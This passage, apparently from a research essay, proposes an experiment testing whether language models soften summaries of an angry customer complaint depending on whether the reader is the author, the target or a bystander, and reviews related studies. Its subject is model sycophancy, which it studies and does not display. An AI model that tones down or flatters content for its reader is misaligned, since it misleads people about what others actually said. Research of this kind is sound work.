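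The missing experiment would ask models to summarise the same angry message for its author, its target and a neutral reader. For the phone customer's complaint, the user could always write "Summarise this message in one sentence", then add "I wrote it", "It's about my work" or "I don't know either person."

The researchers would first have to replace words such as "you" and "your", which would reveal the intended reader. People who didn't know which reader each summary was for would then rate how angry the customer seems and how likely she is to cancel. Human assistants should summarise the same messages for the same readers, because they might also soften the messages for the employee. The test would need many messages, including enthusiastic ones.

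If the employee got milder summaries than the neutral reader, sycophancy would be the likely cause, at least where human assistants showed no such difference. If all three readers got equally mild summaries, the summaries of the enthusiastic messages would help to show whether the cause was a default register or a preference for pleasantness. Repeating the test with a base model, given a few worked examples of the task, would indicate whether later training was responsible.

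Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but a few studies cover parts of it. Chen and Chen tested only messages that a model polished for their authors. Ghafouri and Ferrara changed the audience from an AI agent to a human reader in their final step, but that reader had no stake in the message. The loss of anxiety at that step could therefore reflect either sycophancy or a general tendency to give people calmer text.

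*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) examines whether information survives when a model communicates between a sender and a recipient, but it doesn't compare an author, a target and a bystander. In *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), models acted as neutral mediators in online quarrels. Their interventions were longer, more formal and harder to read than those of humans, and used "you" less often. They were also less confrontational, though about as assertive per sentence. The models were addressing both sides in their own words, so the results don't show how a model would describe one person's anger to the other.
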